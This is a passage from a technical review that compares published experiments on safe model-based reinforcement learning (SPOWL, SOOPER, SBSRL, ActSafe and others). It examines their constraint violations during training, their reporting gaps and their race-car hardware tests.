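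*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that people can't try even a handful of settings on most real systems, such as data-centre cooling. It suggests learning a simulator from existing data and tuning there, which should suit model-based methods, although learned models are often inaccurate over long predictions. An evaluator can imitate this with the two mismatched simulators described earlier, by doing all tuning in the training simulator and then running the learner on the target with its settings fixed. The violations on the target are the ones a user of the method would face, since those in the training simulator are harmless.

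## What published tests of model-based methods have found

Model-based methods are supposed to need less data and violate fewer constraints than model-free ones. In 2021, Zanger and colleagues reported that their constrained model-based method needed 10 to 20 times fewer environment steps than model-free methods. The same year, Yuan and colleagues compared PPO with GP-MPC, a planner that uses a Gaussian process to correct approximate equations of motion. GP-MPC needed far less data, but it had the advantage of starting with those equations. Ma and colleagues' method, CAP, exceeded its speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes on HalfCheetah. SafeDreamer, a 2023 method designed to nearly eliminate constraint violations, extended the model-based approach to camera images.

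Using less data reduces violations even if the learner is no safer at each step, because

total cost = environment steps × cost per step.

CAP's advantage over model-free methods on HalfCheetah came partly from shorter training and partly from a lower rate of unsafe episodes. Only the lower rate suggests that the model helped the learner recognise danger. Isolating that effect requires training every method for the same number of steps.

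### SPOWL at equal steps

In their 2025 tests of SPOWL, Latyshev and colleagues trained every method for 5 million steps on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. SPOWL had no prior policy or offline data. At each step, its planner plans three steps ahead and proposes an action, and a separately trained safe policy proposes another. SPOWL takes the planner's action only if its estimated return is at least as high as that of the policy's action and its estimated cost is no higher.

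The table converts the published cost rates into cost per 1,000 training steps, which is the length of a standard navigation episode.

| Task | TD-MPC2 (unconstrained) | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPOLag, budget 25 | PPOLag, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 51.5 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 36.1 | 22.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 164.1 | 28.0 | 22.1 | 57.0 | 39.7 |
| PointPush1 | 35.3 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 27.6 | 12.3 |
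| PointButton1 | 121.9 | 26.9 | 15.9 | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| CarGoal1 | 56.3 | 11.3 | 12.7 | 34.5 | 21.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 65.9 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 37.6 | 24.9 |
| AntGoal1 | 68.2 | 27.5 | 21.8 | 63.8 | 22.0 |

TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model but ignores cost, has the highest cost per step on every task. As in the pendulum example, a model alone doesn't make a learner safer. TD-MPC2's cost per step is 2.3 to 5.9 times that of SPOWL, which shares its model design.

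SPOWL is designed to keep cost close to zero, so the fairest model-free comparison is PPOLag with a cost budget of 2. At equal steps, SPOWL's rate was 16% to 47% lower on five tasks. It was higher on the other two, DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, but PPOLag learned almost nothing there, with returns of 0 and 0.2. SPOWL was therefore safer on most tasks, though by less than a factor of two. Its use of a model may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods also learn their policies differently.

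SPOWL's final policies look much safer than the ones it used during training. The final policies' cost was at most 5.4 per episode on each of the seven tasks, but the average cost during training exceeded 25 per 1,000 steps on four of them. On PointGoal1, the total training cost was about 66,500, compared with about 7,500 if the final policy had been used throughout. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training and describe reducing them as future work.

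SafeDreamer had a lower cost rate than SPOWL on five tasks, but it learned very little on three of them. Its return was 0.1 on PointButton1, 1.1 on DoggoGoal1 and 0.2 on AntGoal1, compared with 10.0, 19.0 and 38.9 for SPOWL. SafeDreamer did better on PointPush1 than on those three, with about two-thirds of SPOWL's return and a 31% lower cost rate.

A learner that fails at the task still incurs costs. On DoggoGoal1, CPO finished with a return of zero but incurred a cost of 22.4 per 1,000 steps during training, compared with 28.6 for SPOWL. Much of the cost on this task may therefore come from the robot stumbling into hazards before it can walk properly, which a constraint can do little to prevent.

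The study reports return, cost and cost rate together, which few others do. It doesn't report regret, the number of unsafe episodes or the number of runs behind its averages.

### SOOPER and the role of the prior policy

Wendl and colleagues tested their method SOOPER, which uses a prior policy as a fallback, on five simulated tasks: swinging up a cart-pole, walking with a humanoid, walking with a simpler two-legged robot, navigating in Safety Gym, and driving a race car around obstacles. For each task, they trained the prior policy on a system whose physics differed from the target's. For example, the cart-pole's pole length varied by up to 0.1 and the humanoid's friction by up to 0.05. Motor strength also varied.

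SOOPER was compared with CRPO, which puts an adjustable penalty on constraint cost, and SAILR, which, like SOOPER, falls back on a safe policy. Each method was run with five random seeds per task. Every method learned a model, so the comparison can't show what the model contributes.

SOOPER's largest episode cost during training stayed within the limit on all five tasks. Where a competitor also stayed within the limit, SOOPER improved on the prior policy by a similar amount or more. Keeping the largest cost within the limit is a demanding test because noise tends to inflate the largest recorded value. However, the test does not measure total cost, and a learner that stays just under the limit in every episode scores as well as one that incurs no cost.

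Additional tests suggest that SOOPER's safety comes mainly from its takeover rule. Wendl and colleagues kept the rule but replaced SOOPER's policy-learning method with CRPO. The modified algorithm was still safe on all the tasks, but it learned more slowly and reached lower returns.

The prior policy also accounts for much of SOOPER's learning speed, so part of its apparent sample efficiency comes from earlier training. One Safety Gym experiment halved the radius of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15, making it harder to find by chance. SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal and learned the new task. A version that used this policy only as a fallback, and otherwise learned from scratch, failed to converge in 200 episodes.

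SOOPER's learner has to find out which actions make the prior policy take over. When it trains in the model, an episode ends wherever the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the return the prior policy would get from there. The learner can beat that estimate only by finding a safe route with a higher return. When episodes did not end at takeovers, constraint costs stayed high on the cart-pole and race-car tasks. The model was no less accurate in this version, but the learner had no feedback about takeovers and kept causing them.

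SOOPER also stayed safe and lost no return when the target system randomly disturbed its actions. On PointGoal2, it learned safely and reached similar final returns with each of three prior policies that differed in caution. The method therefore doesn't depend on one carefully chosen prior, although all three priors were safe to begin with.

Only one of these tests measured regret. On the cart-pole, Wendl and colleagues varied SOOPER's bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, and average regret was lowest at an intermediate value. The learner failed to expand the set of policies it could certify as safe when the bonus was small, and spent too many episodes exploring when it was large. This result is useful for tuning SOOPER but doesn't show whether SOOPER has less regret than other methods.

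### Constraining sampled models or only the mean

The clearest evidence that model error causes constraint violations comes from comparing learners that differ only in whether they account for that error. On the pendulum, ActSafe (As and colleagues) and SBSRL (Vignola and colleagues) both stayed within the cost limit, while versions that estimated cost from the model's mean prediction alone exceeded it. The result was the same in SBSRL's cart-pole tests, which used five seeds.

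Pessimism reduced ActSafe's final return, but SBSRL's return came close to the best achievable. Vignola and colleagues used the same number of sampled models as ActSafe and found that a smaller safety margin was enough. An unnecessarily large margin may therefore explain some of ActSafe's lost return.

They also compared three ways to draw SBSRL's 30 sampled models:

- keep the same 30 functions throughout learning and trim them as data arrive
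- draw new functions after every episode
- draw each predicted step independently.

On the pendulum, average final returns were −190.3, −195.6 and −185.5, with no violations. On the cart-pole, all three were about −275, but redrawing the functions after every episode led to a small violation. The largest excess over the limit averaged 0.0254 across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0568, which is what one would get if one seed exceeded the limit by 0.127 and the other four stayed within it. If so, reporting that one run in five broke the limit is more useful than reporting the average, which looks negligible.

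The main experiments sampled the model independently at each step, which takes the least computation. The safety theorem doesn't cover this procedure because it assumes that each sampled model stays the same for a whole episode. The absence of constraint violations on the pendulum therefore supports the practical method but doesn't test the theorem.

SBSRL also reached a near-optimal policy on the pendulum sooner than both versions of ActSafe, over five seeds. ActSafe explored without regard to reward for its first three or five episodes, depending on the version, while SBSRL maximises return from the start and has to explore only when its plan would yield too little information. This design difference explains part of the gap, and the faster learning is not evidence that SBSRL had a better model.

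SBSRL's speed depends on a threshold for how much information is enough. A formula gives this threshold in theory, but Vignola and colleagues found it hard to estimate, so they tuned it instead. If the threshold is too high, no safe plan can meet it and the learner drops the requirement early. A very low threshold makes exploration take longer to finish. Tuning affected return more than safety, which is reassuring for anyone who would have to tune the threshold on a physical system.

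For larger systems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks and tested this version on five tasks: a cart-pole, a humanoid, a four-legged robot, a simulated race car and a navigation task. Each task had 25 runs, five from each of the five initial models described earlier. SBSRL stayed within the limit in all of them and earned more than SOOPER, which started from the same offline training. The version that constrained only the mean earned about as much as SBSRL but was not reliably safe.

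MBPO, a model-based method that does not estimate costs pessimistically, exceeded the limit on some tasks. On the others, it stayed within the limit, so those results give little evidence that SBSRL's extra caution was necessary.

These tests have far more runs than most, but the 25 runs of each task share five initial models and one dataset, so they give less evidence about what would happen with different data. The plots show the middle 95% of runs, which usually excludes the worst of the 25. A safety plot should show that run too.

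On the cart-pole, using more than five networks moved the cost further below the limit but reduced return slightly. A plan has to satisfy every network's constraint, and adding networks makes the strictest of these constraints stricter.

### What learners with clean records had to begin with

Because neural networks with random initial weights can't forecast danger, ActSafe (As et al.) has a warm-up of 200,000 steps in its camera-based tests, during which violations carry no penalty. The paper describes this as data collection in a controlled or supervised setting. The warm-up lasts as long as 200 Safety Gym episodes, and the safety requirement in the plots applies only after it ends. Every method compared had the same warm-up, so the comparison is fair, but the results don't show safe learning from the first step.

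Most of the results without constraint violations came from learners that started with a safe policy or offline data. SOOPER started with a safe policy, and SBSRL started with offline data on every system except the pendulum. SPOWL started with neither and often violated its constraint. These studies therefore show that, on larger systems, a model can help a learner stay safe once it has a safe policy or enough data.

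*CAPSULE* (2026) describes a learner that starts with 1 million offline transitions. It then trains online for another million steps on three tasks with speed limits, using the simulated robots Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. At each step, it makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies a control barrier function. This is a function h that is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the limit. The next state must satisfy

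h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state),

where α is between 0 and 1. For the pendulum, h could be 6 minus the speed. With α = 0.2, a rod moving at 5 has h = 1, so h must be at least 0.8 after the next step, which allows a speed of up to 5.2. At 5.9 the rod may speed up only to 5.92. The rule slows the rod's approach to the limit, provided that the model predicts the next speed correctly.

Over five seeds, this learner had fewer violations than TRPO-Lag, PPOLag and FOCOPS on all three tasks, with comparable returns. TRPO-Lag had higher returns on Hopper and Walker but violated the limit much more often. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the model, because the other methods had no offline data and this learner used twice as many transitions. Because it learns its policy with TRPO, the most informative baseline would have been plain TRPO without the barrier, which the paper leaves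 out. The paper counts violations in test episodes, not during training.

Another weakness is that the safety margin ignores how much the networks disagree. Each network predicts the next state and the amount of random noise, and the margin uses only the average of the noise estimates. Suppose two networks predict speeds of 5.4 and 6.2 for the same pendulum action, each with a noise level of 0.05. With a margin of two noise levels, the highest speed the barrier accounts for would be 5.9, although one network predicts a violation at 6.2. The learner can also relax the barrier, for a penalty, if no action satisfies it. Either feature could explain why some violations remain.

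Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, test a learner that moves around a grid. It already knows where each action leads but has to learn which cells are safe. It starts in cells known to be safe and enters a new one only if it can also get back. On a 40 × 40 map of Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29° were unsafe, it had no violations, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes had one. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 for the earlier method.

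The faster method needs more steps because it estimates a cell's safety by averaging measurements from nearby cells. More data reduce the noise in this average but not the error from mixing cells that differ, so the learner has to keep a permanent safety margin. Murali and colleagues state that they gave up sample efficiency for faster computation. This trade-off suits a rover that has a weak processor and can easily make extra moves, but not a machine that wears out with every step. The result doesn't show how errors in a learned dynamics model would affect the method, because the learner knew the dynamics.

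*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports no unsafe states during training for methods that trained only inside a learned model. DrQ-v2, a model-free method that trained in the environment itself, spent about 50,000 steps on the grass in a driving task. The model-based count is zero because those methods did not act in the environment during training, and it excludes any violations in the data used to build the model. DrQ-v2 was trained to maximise return, which gave it no incentive to avoid the grass, so the comparison does not separate the effect of using a model from the effect of training for safety.

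The largest reported reduction in failures comes from Dyna-SAuR, which uses its model to train both a policy and a safety filter. The filter replaces an action with the nearest one that avoids both failure and states where the model is uncertain. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) report that Dyna-SAuR had about 100 times fewer failures than constrained methods without such a filter. The constrained methods were solving an easier problem, because they limit only the expected number of failures. Dyna-SAuR also needs initial data and a definition of failure, and the paper's authors note that it gives no rigorous guarantee.

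### How prediction errors become violations

Planning worsens the effect of model errors. *SAFER* (2026) points out that an optimiser tends to choose plans that exploit errors in regions where the model has no training data.

Frauenknecht and colleagues distinguish between errors in unfamiliar states and small errors that add up over a long prediction. A speed error of 0.02 per step is harmless over one step, but over ten steps it could turn a true speed of 6.1 into a prediction of 5.9. They end a model-generated episode when the networks disagree too much at one step, or when the uncertainty accumulated since the start exceeds a threshold. Limiting every prediction to a few steps also controls the error, but the predictions may then be too short to reveal a danger while the learner can still avoid it.

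Long forecasts from a standard ensemble also spread out too widely, because the ensemble picks one of its networks at random at each step, which makes the networks' disagreement look like randomness in the system. Frauenknecht and colleagues combine the networks' predictions into a single estimate and track the disagreement separately, which allows much longer forecasts.

In other cases, including several of SPOWL's tests, the model predicts states well enough but gets costs wrong. SPOWL learns to predict cost more slowly than motion because unsafe steps are rare in its data. For this reason, a version that always followed the planner had a higher cost rate on PointGoal1 than the full method. On PointPush1, however, planning reduced the cost rate because the learner could predict that a badly placed box would later force it into a hazard.

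SPOWL estimates future cost with five networks, and Latyshev and colleagues tried three ways of combining their estimates. Using the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, using the highest reduced return, and using the average worked best. This result is compatible with the finding that constraining only the mean is unsafe, because SPOWL and SBSRL have different goals. Averaging gave SPOWL a good final policy after many violations in training, whereas SBSRL has to be safe in every episode.

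How far ahead the planner predicts cost also matters. A version of SPOWL's planner that added up predicted cost over only three steps often detected hazards too late. Its threshold also applied to each plan rather than to the whole episode. Latyshev and colleagues calculate that allowing a cost of 1 per three-step plan could add up to about 70 violations in 200 steps. Adding an estimate of all later cost solved that problem, but early in training the estimates were so high that almost no plan met the threshold, and learning stalled. Raising the threshold to restart learning caused violations to increase steeply.

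Model-free learners also underestimate cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes this to estimating future cost as if the learner will choose the action with the lowest estimate. The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. For example, if three actions each have a true future cost of 5 but are estimated at 4, 5 and 6, the learner uses 4. This bias probably also causes some violations by model-based learners, which a better dynamics model wouldn't prevent.

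An evaluator with a simulator can find out which prediction was wrong. Suppose the pendulum learner forecast an episode cost of 3 and the actual cost was 12. The evaluator applies the true cost function to the speeds the model predicted. If the result is 3, the model predicted the wrong speeds. If it is 12, the speeds were about right and the learner's cost predictor misclassified unsafe speeds as safe.

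*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting what a learner does when it finds no acceptable plan, along with its prediction horizon, how often it replans and its safety margin. Otherwise, a robot that often stops could appear to have a better model of danger.

### What the studies measured

| Study | Violations in training | Cumulative regret | Data used | Baseline that ignores cost | Runs |
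|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues (ActSafe) | Total cost on the pendulum, cost curves in Safety Gym | No | Ten episodes, or a warm-up of 200,000 steps plus training | Yes, an exploration method | 10 in Safety Gym |
| Latyshev and colleagues (SPOWL) | Cost rate | No | 5 million steps | Yes, TD-MPC2 | Not stated |
| Wendl and colleagues (SOOPER) | Largest episode cost | One task, no competitors | Online training after a prior policy | No | 5 |
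| *CAPSULE* | No, test episodes only | No | 1 million offline and 1 million online | No | 5 |
| Vignola and colleagues (SBSRL) | Largest violation, cost curves | No | Online training, mostly after offline data | MBPO, which has no pessimism about cost | 5 or 25 |
| Murali and colleagues | Number of violations | No | Steps on a grid with known dynamics | No | Not stated |

No study covers every column. Cumulative regret is the measure they report least often, although most of these papers plot return during learning, and an evaluator with a reference return could calculate regret from those curves. The studies also measure violations in different ways. The published figures don't show whether SPOWL's largest episode cost was bad or what SOOPER's cost rate was, so there is no sound way to rank the two.

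The tests of SOOPER and *CAPSULE* did not include a model-free learner with the same prior knowledge as the model-based one. SOOPER's competitors all had a model, and *CAPSULE*'s model-free competitors had no offline data. SPOWL's tests gave no method any prior knowledge, so they provide the best available estimate of what a model contributes per step, although the methods also differ in other ways.

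### The race car

Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both later tested their methods on a physical remote-controlled race car that has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller acts 60 times per second, which leaves about 17 milliseconds per action. Both methods train a policy between episodes, so the car doesn't have to wait for a planner. Commands and position measurements arrive with a delay, which many simulated tasks leave out.

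SOOPER started with a policy trained in a simulator built from the equations of motion. Over five runs, it roughly doubled that policy's reward while keeping average cost within the limit. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a policy trained offline on 25,000 recorded transitions (about ten minutes of driving). SOOPER again improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit. The policy used to drive the car for those recordings had been trained in the simulator, so the simulator contributed to both experiments.

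SBSRL also started with 25,000 real transitions from a safe but mediocre policy, then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. Vignola and colleagues gave the learner a short history of measurements and commands to cope with the delays. This increased its input from nine numbers to 45, so they used the version with five networks. SBSRL stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the starting policy. A version that constrained only the mean estimate incurred higher costs, despite starting with the same data.

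This last comparison is the best evidence that a simulated result carried over to hardware. Constraining only the mean was less safe on the simulated pendulum, cart-pole and larger tasks, and also on the car. The size of the difference may not carry over, and three runs are too few to measure it precisely.

The car can hit the tyres lightly and still count as safe, because the cost is the kinetic energy lost in hitting them and SBSRL allows a budget of 15. Both papers plot the average cost over runs, with its standard error. If one of SBSRL's three runs had an episode cost of 40 and the other two had none, the average would be 13.3, within the budget. Publishing the cost of every episode in every run would show whether this happened.

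The two hardware papers above share several authors and use the same car, task and general approach, so they are closer to one line of experiments than to independent replications. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a test on a different machine, the Mini Wheelbot, an unstable robot that balances on a wheel. A policy trained in a learned model outperformed a conventional predictive controller after 11 minutes of real data. This supports the claim about sample efficiency on hardware, but the test compared racing performance, not constraint violations.

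None of these experiments shows that a learner can be safe on hardware without a good starting point. The race-car learners began with a policy or data from a controller that was already safe enough to drive, and the obstacles were tyres, which do little damage in a collision. The tests also relied on returning the car to its starting position after every episode. SBSRL required 450 resets, from 75 episodes in each of three runs of two versions. Vignola and colleagues list learning without resets as future work, since a robot outside the laboratory may have nobody to reset it.
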